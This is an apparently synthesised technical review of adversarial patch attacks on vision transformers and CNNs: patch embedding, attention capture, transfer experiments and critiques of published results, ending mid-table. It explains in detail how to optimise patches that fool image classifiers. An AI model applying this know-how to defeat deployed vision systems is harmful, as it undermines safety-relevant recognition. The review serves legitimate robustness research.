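# Adversarial patches against vision transformers and whether they must line up with the image grid

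## How a vision transformer reads an image, and what an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a pattern, confined to one region of an image, that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer. Patches made for convolutional networks (CNNs), the older family of image models, can work from anywhere in view. Vision transformers (ViTs) divide every image into a fixed grid of squares. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) argued that earlier patches fooled ViTs only when placed exactly on that grid, which made printed patches impractical. How far this holds depends on how a ViT processes pixels at its input and on what the earlier patches were optimised for.

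Most papers call the squares "patches" too, which is confusing next to an adversarial patch. "Grid cell" is the clearer name for a square.

### From pixels to tokens

The transformer began as a network for sentences. It takes in a list of vectors, called tokens, one for each word or piece of a word. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, wanted to feed it images with as few changes as possible, so they needed a way to turn a picture into such a list. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels and cells of 16×16 pixels, it goes like this:

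1. Cut the image into cells that neither overlap nor leave gaps. Since 224/16 = 14, there are 14×14 = 196 of them.
2. Write out the pixels of each cell in a fixed order. With three colour values per pixel, that gives 16×16×3 = 768 numbers.
3. Multiply these 768 numbers by a learned matrix E. This linear map is the patch embedding, its output is the token for that cell, and all 196 cells share the same E. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, a token also happens to have 768 entries; in ViT-Large it has 1,024.
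4. Put one more learned vector, the class token, at the front of the list. It has no pixels behind it.
5. Add a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens.

In symbols, with x₁ to x₁₉₆ for the flattened cells:

z₀ = [x_class; x₁E; x₂E; … ; x₁₉₆E] + E_pos

The model needs the position vectors because the rest of the network does not take the order of the list into account. These vectors start out with no information about which cells are neighbours, so the model has to learn the layout of the picture in training. Only E encodes where a pixel sits inside its cell, because it has a separate row of weights for each of the 768 places in the cell.

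The patch embedding is in fact a convolution, though an unusual one. A convolution moves a small block of weights, the kernel, across the image and at each stop adds up weight times pixel value; the stride is the distance between stops. Take column k of E and fold its 768 weights back into a block W_k of 16×16×3. Entry k of the token for the cell in row r and column s of the grid is then

y_k(r, s) = Σ W_k(i, j, c) · x(16r + i, 16s + j, c)

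where i and j run from 0 to 15 and c over the three colours. This is exactly the output of a kernel 16 pixels wide that moves 16 pixels at a time. Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, make the same identification and point out how far it departs from normal practice in CNNs, where designers have settled on small kernels and small strides.

ResNet-50, the CNN used most often in these comparisons, begins with a 7×7 convolution of stride two, followed by a pooling step that also has stride two, as *Robust Principles* (2023) describes. Neighbouring convolution windows share five of their seven columns, so a pixel away from the border enters between 9 and 16 windows, whereas in a ViT it enters one. If a pattern shifts by two pixels, the first layer of ResNet-50 produces the same values, moved over by one position. A one-pixel shift does not give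 an exact match, even in ResNet-50. The ViT's first layer produces the same values only when the pattern shifts by whole cells. Any other shift changes the weight applied to every pixel of the pattern and moves some of the pixels into the next cell.

None of this is essential to transformers. Xiao and colleagues replaced the single large convolution with a short stack of overlapping 3×3 convolutions that also produces a 14×14 array of tokens. They did this to make training more stable, and accuracy also rose by one to two percentage points on ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Tokens from such a stack do not have sharp borders in the image.

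### Attention

The 197 tokens then pass through a series of layers, 12 in ViT-Base. Each layer mixes information between tokens by self-attention and then applies a small two-layer network to every token separately. The formula for attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors of length d. Q, K and V hold these vectors as rows. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The softmax exponentiates each entry and divides each row by its sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of all the values. So a token's query determines how much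 weight it gives to other tokens, its key determines how much weight they give to it, and its value is what they include in their averages.

Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, a large d would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines the results. ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer, each with d = 64.

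Two features of this design matter for an attacker. First, only the class token's final vector goes to the classifier, so information from the pixels has to reach that token through attention. Second, the attention formula has no term for distance, so a patch that covers a single cell changes one token directly but can affect all 197 after one layer of attention. In a CNN, by contrast, the influence of a small region spreads outwards layer by layer.

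Two relatives of the original ViT, DeiT and Swin, appear often in work on adversarial patches. DeiT, from *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020), keeps the ViT architecture but trains on ImageNet alone, whereas the best original ViTs had needed hundreds of millions of images. Its small version is close in size to ResNet-50, which makes the two natural to compare. Swin, from *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), starts from much smaller cells of 4×4 pixels, computes attention only inside windows of 7×7 tokens, shifts those windows between layers, and merges neighbouring tokens as the network gets deeper.

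### The adversarial patch of 2017

Earlier attacks on image classifiers mostly changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on being inconspicuous. They replaced one region of the image entirely and allowed any colours in it. Their patch p̂ is the solution of

p̂ = argmax_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

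Here A(p, x, l, t) is the picture x with the patch p pasted at location l after a transformation t (a rotation or a change of size). Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the classifier gives to ŷ, the class the attacker wants. E is the average over a set of pictures X, a range of transformations T and a range of locations L, so the best patch is the one that does best on average over all three.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the attacker estimates it by sampling. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed this method, called expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* for objects photographed from many angles. At each step they drew new transformations at random, computed the gradient through them and adjusted the object's texture. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle, which a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.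 In general, the wider the range of transformations, the larger the change they had to make. Brown and colleagues similarly observed that a patch meant to work on every image and at every location needs to be much bigger than one made for a single image and location.

The original adversarial patch was placed at random positions in both training and testing. For each patch size, Brown and colleagues pasted the patch at random locations into 400 randomly chosen test images. If the locations are uniform over pixels, only about one in 256 (16×16) falls exactly on a 16-pixel grid, so a patch trained this way is off the grid for almost all of its training. The training objective isn't specific to CNNs, but all five models they attacked were CNNs. The ViT came three years later, so their results don't show how the same method would affect one.

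They also printed a patch as a sticker and placed it beside a banana on a table. A classifier's label for a photograph of the table changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

### Kinds of patch attack

People use the word "patch" for attacks that differ considerably in difficulty, and several disagreements about ViTs arise because people are comparing different kinds of attack.

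An attacker optimises an image-specific patch for one picture and makes a new one for the next, whereas a universal patch has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen. Most early patch attacks on ViTs were image-specific. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, chose image-specific patches because universal ones had very low success rates at the size they wanted to study, a single cell or about 0.5% of the image.

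A patch can also be made to work at one location in the image or at many. LaVAN, a patch attack that Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg published in 2018, has been described both ways. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) describes LaVAN patches as transferable across images and locations. Gu and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that a patch made on one image for a ResNet stops working after a shift of one pixel. The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to patches trained differently, because a patch optimised at one fixed spot is not trained to work anywhere else.

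A targeted attack must make the model predict one chosen class, such as "toaster", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The untargeted attack is far easier when there are 999 wrong classes.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can use its gradients to make the patch. A black-box attacker has neither, but can query the victim repeatedly and keep whatever changes help, or make the patch on a surrogate, a model the attacker does have, and hope it also works on the victim. Brown and colleagues tested the surrogate method by training a patch on four of their five CNNs and attacking the fifth. Attacks without the victim's gradients can be much weaker. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, attacked ViT-B with a patch the size of one cell. A black-box random search left the model correct on 49.8% of images, while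 an ordinary gradient attack with access to the weights reduced that to 13.5%.

Patch attacks can be digital or physical. In a digital attack, the attacker overwrites pixels in the image file and can place the patch exactly. In a physical attack, a camera photographs a printed patch, whose exact position on the pixel grid depends on distance, angle and cropping. Printing also alters the colours. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, lists the patch of Brown and colleagues as a physical attack and LaVAN as a digital one, both white-box. Attacks that are both physical and black-box are the hardest. When Brown and colleagues tried their printed sticker on a third party's phone app, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

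### Three ways of counting success

| Metric | Counted over | What counts | A stronger attack gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | images the model gets right without the patch | any wrong answer | a higher number |
| Attack success rate (ASR), targeted | usually the same images | the attacker's chosen class | a higher number |
| Robust accuracy | all test images | the right answer despite the patch | a lower number |

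Researchers disagree on which metric to use. Gu and colleagues call the fooling rate the standard metric, while Khanal and colleagues call robust accuracy standard, reported together with clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a model gets right. Shao reports the ASR. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, chose robust accuracy over the ASR because they wanted to rank models by robustness.

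Robust accuracy has a ceiling that differs from model to model, because no attack is needed for the mistakes a model already makes. In the tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, ViT-B had a clean accuracy of 85.0% and the smallest DeiT 69.4%. Suppose a patch brought both down to 60%. It would have cost ViT-B 29% of its correct answers and the small DeiT only 14%. If the patch never turns a wrong answer into a right one, a rough conversion is

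fooling rate ≈ 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

which turns ResNet-50's fall from 80.6% to 55.1% in the same tests into a fooling rate of about 32%. Even then the pools of images may differ. Gu and colleagues count only images that both of the models under comparison classify correctly, so the pool depends on the pairing.

The fooling rate cannot be converted to a targeted ASR. An image classified as neither its true class nor the target class counts as a success only under the fooling rate, and the number of such images cannot be worked out from the published totals.

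The kind of attack can affect the result as much as the choice of metric. Gu and colleagues attacked DeiT-small with an image-specific patch the size of one grid cell. The fooling rate was 61.5% when the patch was aligned with the grid and any wrong answer counted as a success. It fell to 24.9% when the model had to output a randomly chosen target class. When the patch was placed at random in the image and any wrong answer counted, the rate was 47.9%.

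## Why patches made for convolutional networks do poorly against vision transformers

An attacker who has a patch made for a CNN can try to fool a ViT by pasting the finished patch unchanged into the ViT's input images, or by running the same optimisation again with the ViT in place of the CNN. Papers call both approaches "transfer", although their results differ a great deal. This section calls the first "pattern transfer" and the second "method transfer".

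In a 2024 conference paper, *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, Ming, Ren and colleagues do not clearly separate method transfer from pattern transfer. They write that methods designed for CNNs are less effective when applied directly to ViTs, which sounds like method transfer, and that these methods have very low transferability to ViTs, which sounds like pattern transfer. In their experiments, they compute noise on one ViT, the surrogate, and test it on other ViTs and on CNNs. A low score could mean that the method failed on the surrogate or that the noise worked only there. They mean the latter, since they blame overfitting to the surrogate. They also study faint noise spread over the whole image, so their statements are not evidence about patches.

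### Pattern transfer

The early measurements of pattern transfer between CNNs and ViTs also used whole-image noise. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, took pairs of models and, for each pair, 1,000 images that both classified correctly. They computed noise on one model with three gradient attacks, tested it on the other, and kept the highest of the three fooling rates. On ImageNet the noise could change each pixel by at most 6.2% of its range. Besides ViTs and ordinary ResNets they tested Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNets with pretraining on a larger collection of images. Some of their ImageNet fooling rates, in per cent:

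| Noise made on | tested on ViT-B/16 | on ViT-L/16 | on ResNet-50 | on ResNet-152 | on BiT-152x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1 | 44.0 | 40.1 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | – | 86.7 | 24.4 |
| BiT-50 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 18.7 | 24.9 |
| BiT-152x4 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 15.1 | 12.0 | – |

Noise from a CNN transfers poorly to ViTs here, while noise from a ViT transfers somewhat better to CNNs. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, found the same asymmetry with different models. But ResNet-50's noise fooled BiT-152x4, another CNN, about as rarely as it fooled ViT-B/16, and noise from BiT-50 transferred poorly even to the larger BiT model. Patterns often transfer poorly between models that differ enough in design or training, even when both are CNNs.

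The attack method itself did transfer to ViTs in the same study. Mahmood and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps, directly on each of their seven ImageNet models, and robust accuracy fell to 0.0% on all of them, including the ViTs.

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides a ready-made set of patches for testing new models. It contains ten universal patches of 50×50 pixels, about 5% of the image, each optimised for a different target class. Pintor and colleagues optimised them on three CNNs at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), with random rotations and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre. They then tried the patches on 127 models but name no ViT among them, so the dataset doesn't measure transfer from CNNs to ViTs.

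It does supply a baseline for that comparison. The patches produced the target class in 25.6%, 43.1% and 61.0% of images on the three CNNs used in the optimisation. On three ordinary CNNs not used in it, they did so in 9.0% (GoogLeNet), 1.7% (MobileNet) and 10.6% (Inception v3) of images. A ViT that gave the target class 5% of the time would therefore be behaving like an unfamiliar CNN. The patches also lowered accuracy without producing the target class, and GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 46.9%. Part of such a drop comes from covering 5% of the image, because random patches lowered accuracy too, though by less.

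Gu and colleagues tested whether patch patterns made for one model fool another, using all twelve ordered pairs of two CNNs (ResNet-50 and ResNet-18) and two ViTs (DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny). With image-specific patches the size of one grid cell, no fooling rate exceeded 2.2%. They report that the patches hardly transferred whether or not they were aligned with the grid. These results are not strong evidence of a barrier between CNNs and ViTs, because the patches also transferred poorly between models of the same kind. The rates were 0.16% and 0.09% between the two ResNets, and 1.79% and 0.13% between the two DeiTs.

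The patches hardly worked on other pictures either, even with the model unchanged. A one-cell patch made for one image fooled DeiT-small on 2.1% of other images and DeiT-tiny on 6.4%. With patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the picture, the rates rose to 13.4% and 21.5%, compared with 8.1% for ResNet-50 and 10.6% for ResNet-18. A pattern tuned so closely to one picture has little chance of fooling a new model of any type, so the experiment shows that image-specific patches transfer poorly but provides little evidence about ViTs in particular.

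### Method transfer

Results conflict on whether patch methods developed for CNNs also work well on ViTs. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) used the universal, untargeted version of the attack by Brown and colleagues and optimised new patches on each model tested. Averaged over five runs on the ImageNet validation images, the ViTs were more robust than the CNN, including ViTs with fewer parameters. Because no patch was moved from one model to another, this comparison shows that the method did worse on ViTs, but doesn't test whether patches made for CNNs fail on them.

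Gu and colleagues also found that LaVAN, an image-specific attack from the CNN era, worked better on ViTs. One grid-aligned patch the size of a single cell fooled ResNet-50 on 30.6% of images, about half the rate for DeiT-small. Two such patches fooled ResNet-50 on 59.3% of images and DeiT-small on 95.4%, and four raised the rates to 87.2% and 100%. DeiT-small was still easier to fool when the patch was placed at random positions, so alignment cannot explain the whole gap.

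One of the two studies used universal patches and the other used image-specific ones, and they also trained their models differently. Gu and colleagues retrained their ResNets with exactly the recipe used for DeiT, whereas Naseer and colleagues list their DeiTs as trained with augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and their standard ResNet-50 as trained without it. Such choices can matter as much as architecture. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with two techniques for stabilising training that BiT also uses. The fooling rate was 51.3% with one of them and 71.1% with both. Lovisotto and colleagues also argue that gradients passing through attention can be weak, so an ordinary gradient attack may understate how vulnerable a ViT is.

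None of these experiments varies only one factor, so it is unclear which difference reverses the result. Regardless, LaVAN is a counterexample to the general claim that CNN attack methods do poorly on ViTs.

### Proposed causes

One common explanation is that CNNs rely on fine local texture and ViTs more on shape, so a patch full of misleading texture affects a ViT less. Naseer and colleagues did find a difference in reliance on shape. They measured shape bias, the fraction of correct decisions that a model bases on an object's shape when its texture suggests something else, and DeiT-small scored higher than ResNet-50.

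They also came close to testing whether relying less on texture protects against patches. They trained DeiTs on a version of ImageNet whose images had lost their original local textures, which raised DeiT-small's shape bias to 0.93, about the human level. These models were significantly more vulnerable to patches than ordinary DeiTs, and so was a ResNet-50 trained on the same images. This counts against the simple texture explanation but doesn't refute it. The DeiTs were trained without augmentation, and DeiT-small's accuracy on normal photographs was only 52.5%, so they may have had other weaknesses. No one tried CNN-made patches on them either.

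Aldahdooh and colleagues studied texture by splitting the noise into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture and high ones are fine detail. Noise made on ResNet-50 was mostly at low frequencies, while noise made on ViT-B/16 covered the whole range. They concluded that ViTs depend less on low-level features, and that an attacker has to disturb more of the spectrum to fool them. The data only weakly support that conclusion, because fine texture is high-frequency detail and the ViT's noise extended further into the high frequencies. Under one of their attacks the pattern reversed, and ResNet noise covered a wider range than noise from two of the smaller ViTs and one hybrid. At most, these results are indirect evidence about whole-image noise.

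Attention may also explain why these patches do poorly. A CNN's overlapping filters pass on a disturbance regardless of its content, but in a ViT the other tokens can give it little weight. A patch made for a CNN might do no more harm than a smudge if it produces no key that strongly matches the other tokens' queries.

ViTs tolerate blacked-out or corrupted grid cells well. When Naseer and colleagues blacked out a random half of the cells, DeiT-small still classified 70% of images correctly, while ResNet-50 managed 0.1%. They repeated the test with the black squares shifted off the grid, to rule out an unfair advantage for ViTs. The general trend stayed the same, though ViT-L lost a good deal of accuracy. Gu and colleagues used ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur instead of black squares. With 96 of the 196 cells corrupted, the fooling rate was 7.4% for DeiT-small and 18.2% for ResNet-50.

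Attention appears to be a weakness, however, when the patch is made on the victim itself. Gu and colleagues tested Mixer, which cuts the image into the same kind of grid but has no attention, and found a fooling rate of 31.36% under a one-cell patch, close to ResNet-50's. Experiments therefore support the claims that ViTs cope well with meaningless disturbances and that attention makes them vulnerable to patches designed for them. It is still conjecture that a patch made on a CNN is a meaningless disturbance to a ViT. To test this, someone would have to paste such a patch into an image and record how much attention it receives.

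The last explanation needs no special property of ViTs. An attacker tunes a patch to the filters of one model, and another model has different filters, so there is no reason for the pattern to produce a damaging token there. A rough calculation shows how large the loss could be. Let g_C be the gradient of the CNN's loss with respect to the 768 pixel values in one grid cell, and g_V the same gradient for the ViT. A small change δ to the pixels raises the ViT's loss by about

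ΔL_V ≈ g_V · δ

If the attacker can see only the CNN and moves the pixels along g_C, the gain against the transformer is cos(g_C, g_V) times the gain from an equally long step along g_V. For two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, the magnitude of that cosine is typically about 1/√768, or 4%. Real patches change pixels far too much for this approximation to hold, and the gradients of models trained on the same photographs are related. Still, the estimate shows why it is natural to assume that a patch made for a CNN will fail against a transformer, and why any success needs an explanation.

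The near-zero rates that Gu and colleagues found between two ResNets and between two DeiTs fit this account well, but results for whole-image noise fit it less well. On CIFAR-10, noise that Mahmood and colleagues made on ViT-B/32, a ViT with cells 32 pixels wide, fooled ViT-B/16 on 84.1% of images, even though the two models have different grids and patch embeddings. The models evidently share some sensitivities despite having separate input filters.

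How a patch is made probably affects how much it can exploit sensitivities that different models share. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches for one image and one position, the patches looked like noise for both ResNet and DeiT. When they optimised over many images and positions, recognisable parts of the target object appeared in the patches for both models. A pattern that resembles a toaster has some chance of fooling any model trained to recognise toasters. This is the most likely reason why universal patches transfer better than image-specific ones, but none of these studies tests it in isolation, for instance by swapping the patch embedding and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

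### A patch attack guided by a CNN that succeeds on ViTs

The most striking apparent counterexample is *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, September 2025), which reports attack success rates above 99% on several ViTs and CNNs. It uses a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and describes the victim as a black box. Taken at face value, the result would mean that an attack can use knowledge from a CNN to defeat ViTs almost every time.

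Their training loop contains four networks:

- A generator, the only network whose weights change, turns a starting image called the seed patch into the adversarial patch.
- A frozen ResNet-50 chooses the position. Grad-CAM, a technique that uses gradients to map which regions of a picture support a given class, produces a heat map for the target class, and the patch goes at its peak.
- A frozen VGG16, another CNN, compares the finished patch with the seed, and the generator pays a penalty for differences. This keeps the patch realistic.
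- The victim, also frozen, supplies the probability of the target class for the patched image. The main term of the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

So the generator learns from the model it attacks. Kazoom and colleagues say that they need no gradients from the victim, but their update rule follows the gradient of the whole loss, and the gradient of the main term can reach the generator only through the victim. An attacker without that access would have to estimate the gradient from many queries, and Kazoom and colleagues describe no procedure for this. Only a location carries over from ResNet-50 to the ViT. The pattern is made anew for each victim, so this is transfer of the method, not of a finished patch.

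Their attack success rates on ImageNet, in per cent, vary widely with size and placement:

| Victim | 32×32, centre | 32×32, random | 32×32, Grad-CAM | 64×64, centre | 64×64, random | 64×64, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (CNN) | 91.51 | 29.46 | 99.71 | 79.67 | 14.62 | 99.59 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 4.75 | 4.98 | 97.75 | 50.52 | 8.73 | 99.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.74 | 2.66 | 98.38 | 79.89 | 87.91 | 99.99 |
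| ViT-B/32 | 98.01 | 22.26 | 33.39 | 83.91 | 27.64 | 99.93 |
| ViT-L/16 | 65.88 | 22.26 | 95.35 | 67.92 | 44.21 | 99.89 |
| Swin-B | 67.78 | 6.71 | 99.30 | 81.93 | 19.61 | 99.83 |

At random positions, the small patch, which covers about 2% of the image, nearly fails on ViT-B/16. It does almost as badly on ResNet-50, so the ViT's grid cannot be the only reason. The published training procedure uses only Grad-CAM placement, and the paper does not specify whether the generator was retrained for the other two placements. If it was not, the random-placement results come from patches tested at positions where they were never trained.

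The individual numbers may be unreliable. The main text defines the success rate as the share of images classified as the target, while the appendix defines it as the share given any wrong label. ViT-B/16 misclassifies about 22% of the unpatched images, so a rate of 2.66% over all images makes sense only under the main text's definition. With the small patch, the results for random positions are identical to two decimal places for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16, which suggests a copying error. A second table has the same clean accuracy as the main table's entry for ViT-B/16 with the large patch, but it lists 99.89% for the centre and 97.91% for random positions instead of 79.89% and 87.91%.

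The seed patch may also account for some of the attack's success. When Kazoom and colleagues removed the victim from the loss and trained the generator only to reproduce the seed, they still recorded target-class success of 15% to 18%. An arbitrary picture would almost never achieve that with 1,000 classes, so the seed probably already resembles the target.

Two of the three placements also favour the grid, which the paper does not discuss. In an image 224 pixels wide, a centred 32-pixel patch begins 96 pixels from the edge, a multiple of both 16 and 32. It therefore lines up exactly with the grids of ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, the two models against which it did best at the centre. Grad-CAM on the last layers of ResNet-50 gives a map of only 7×7 values, and when the map is enlarged to full size in the ordinary way, its peaks fall at the middle of 32-pixel squares. A patch centred on such a peak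 has its edges on the 16-pixel grid or about one pixel away from it. Only random placement tests a wide range of offsets from the grid, and against ViT-B/16 it gave success rates of 2.66% with the small patch and 87.91% with the large one. On a benchmark of German traffic signs, where the same type of model classifies 99.93% of clean images correctly, the large patch at random positions succeeded only 3.71% of the time.

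## Attacks that capture attention from a single grid cell

In 2021 and 2022, four research groups attacked ViTs with patches that cover one grid cell, about 0.5% of a 224×224 image. All four placed the patch exactly on a cell, made a new patch for every image and had full access to the model's weights. They differed mainly in how they chose the cell and what they optimised. Their results overturned the early view that ViTs generally resist attacks better than CNNs. The usual explanation is attention capture, in which the patch's token draws so much attention that its content outweighs the rest of the image.

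### How one token can take over

Take one query in a ViT with 197 tokens, and call its scaled dot product with a key the score. Suppose the hostile token's key scores s and the other 196 keys all score 0. The softmax then gives the hostile token the weight

a = eˢ / (eˢ + 196)

| Score s | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight a | 0.5% | 9.3% | 43.1% | 93.8% | 99.1% |

A key can reach an attention score of 8. In ViT-Base, queries and keys have 64 entries, so the score is their dot product divided by √64 = 8. If the entries are typically about 1 in size, both vectors have a length of about 8, and a key that points in exactly the same direction as the query scores 8 × 8 / 8 = 8.

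At that score, the attention output for this query is 94% the hostile token's value and 6% the average of the others. If the same happens for every query, all 197 tokens, including the class token, receive almost the same vector. The layer adds this vector to each token's existing contents, so the old information is not lost immediately, but the patch can capture attention again in later layers.

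A single key can capture every query only if it matches all of them. Lovisotto and colleagues studied when this is possible in a simplified model of attention. They drew random token vectors whose entries had mean μ and variance 1, and multiplied them by −w to get queries and by w to get keys. The attacker could change each entry of one token by at most ε, and had to make at least 95% of the queries give that token 99% of their weight. The ε needed for this shrank as w, μ and the number of dimensions d grew.

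A short calculation shows why. If the attacker lowers every entry of the hostile token by ε, its score with another token's query rises by w²ε/√d times the sum of that token's entries. The sum has mean μd and standard deviation √d, so the rise is about

Δs ≈ w²ε(μ√d ± 1)

When μ = 0, the score rises for about half of the queries and falls for the rest. Once μ√d is well above 1, it rises for nearly all of them. The queries then form one cluster and the keys another, so moving a key towards the queries brings it closer to all of them at once.

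Lovisotto and colleagues argue that trained ViTs meet these conditions. The inputs to attention usually have a non-zero mean, and training makes the query and key matrices much larger. In the first layer, the largest singular value of their product, which measures how much the product can stretch a vector, was 61 for a trained ViT-B and 175 for a trained DeiT-B, compared with 0.8 before training.

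### A matched comparison of DeiT and ResNet

Gu and colleagues compared DeiTs and ResNets of similar size and training, and fooled DeiT-small about twice as often as ResNet-50 with a one-cell patch. Among the smaller models, they fooled DeiT-tiny 63.3% of the time and ResNet-18 39.4%. They made each patch by filling one cell with noise and taking up to 10,000 gradient steps to lower the probability of the true class. The patch stayed in the same cell during each attack, but they repeated the attack at cells all over the image. Successful attacks took an average of 294 steps on DeiT-small and 455 on ResNet-50, compared with 65 on DeiT-tiny and 342 on ResNet-18.

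Under ordinary corruptions the ranking was reversed, and DeiT-small was fooled less often than ResNet-50. This held even when all 196 cells were corrupted at the highest severity, with fooling rates of 38.9% for DeiT-small and 49.8% for ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which attackers can steer towards a cell they have altered.

Their measurements support this account, though they show only partial capture. They computed how strongly the true class's score depended on each pixel of the attacked image. The patch covered 0.51% of the image and accounted for 1.98% of this sensitivity on DeiT-small, compared with 0.42% on ResNet-50. The most sensitive pixel lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet-50. In their formal analysis, by contrast, the patch's attention weight is close to 1. Their maps combining the attention weights of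 all layers also show attention shifting to the patch in selected examples.

Fooling rates on the DeiTs were similar wherever the cell was in the image, whereas patches on ResNets worked best near the centre. Because photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, Gu and colleagues repeated the ResNet test with images whose main object was in a corner. The centre was still the most vulnerable place, probably because a pixel there influences more of a CNN's later units than one at the edge does. The patches in these tests were made separately for each position, and moving a finished patch is a harder test.

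Gu and colleagues then trained and attacked other architectures. Every CNN they tried was more robust than the ViTs, and Swin was as robust as the CNNs. LeViT, a hybrid that begins with convolutions and continues with attention, fell in between. Gu and colleagues conjecture that Swin's small attention windows stop one token from affecting the whole image, and that shifting the windows between layers makes a single token harder to exploit. The low fooling rate on Mixer, mentioned earlier, suggests that the grid alone does not explain the weakness. Flattening the softmax lowered fooling rates on DeiT and LeViT but hardly changed Swin's, which is further evidence that attention is the cause.

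### Choosing the cell

In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021) chose which cell to attack separately for each image. They computed the gradient of the loss for every pixel, picked the cell with the largest total, and then optimised its contents. On 300 ImageNet images, attacking one cell this way reduced accuracy to 13.6% for a ViT, 17.3% for a DeiT, 26.9% for Mixer, 19.9% for ResNet-50 and 49.5% for ResNet-101. With 300 images, the difference between ResNet-50 and the DeiT is within sampling error. Of the two ResNets, only ResNet-101 did much better than the ViTs.

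Patch-Fool, the attack by Fu and colleagues, uses attention both to choose the cell and to design its contents. It first runs the clean image through the model and adds up the attention that each token receives in layer 5, over all heads and queries. The cell with the highest total becomes the patch. The attack then maximises

J = J_CE + α Σ_l Σ_h,i a_p(l, h, i)

where J_CE is the usual classification loss and a_p(l, h, i) is the attention weight that query i gives to the patch's token p in head h of layer l. The factor α is 0.002. The two parts of the loss can pull the pixels in opposite directions, and when they do, the attack removes the conflicting part of the gradient. On DeiT-B this correction was essential. Robust accuracy was 22.1% with the classification loss alone, 63.5% when Fu and colleagues simply added the attention term, and 19.0% with the correction.

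The tests used 2,500 images and the publicly released DeiTs and ResNets. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under an attack that uses only the classification loss and chooses cells by attention for DeiTs and by gradient size for ResNets.

| Model | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 4.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.66 | 2.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
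| DeiT-small | 6.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.00 | 6.65 | 2.56 | 1.04 |
| DeiT-B | 22.12 | 1.32 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-152 | 22.64 | 7.41 | 2.64 | 1.28 |

The parts of Patch-Fool that use attention add fairly little. DeiT-small's robust accuracy was 6.3% when the cell was chosen by attention and 7.4% when it was chosen at random, and the attention loss lowered DeiT-B's accuracy by about three percentage points. Most of the damage comes from an ordinary gradient attack with complete control of one cell. The choice of cell mattered more for ResNet-50, which scored 31.6% with a random cell and 24.0% with a chosen one. This fits the finding by Gu and colleagues that position matters more for CNNs.

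Fu and colleagues also attacked models trained to resist faint adversarial noise across the whole image. This training raised DeiT-tiny's robust accuracy under a one-cell patch from 4.0% to 22.5%, close to the 23.5% of a ResNet-18 trained the same way. With two cells, DeiT-tiny was again well behind, at 6.3% compared with the ResNet-18's 11.6%.

### When the ranking of ViTs and CNNs reverses

Two variants of Patch-Fool limit how much of a cell the attacker may change. One of them, the sparse variant, limits the number of pixels. When the attacker could change 0.05% of the image's pixels, about a tenth of one cell, DeiT-small was correct on 69.0% of images and ResNet-50 on 57.0%. At 0.4%, about four fifths of the cell, DeiT-small was correct on only 16.6% and ResNet-50 on 26.5%.

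Fu and colleagues also kept the number of changed pixels constant at 0.5% of the image, nearly a full cell's worth, and spread them over more and more cells. Robust accuracy in per cent was:

| Changed pixels spread over | 1 cell | 4 cells | 16 cells | all 196 cells |
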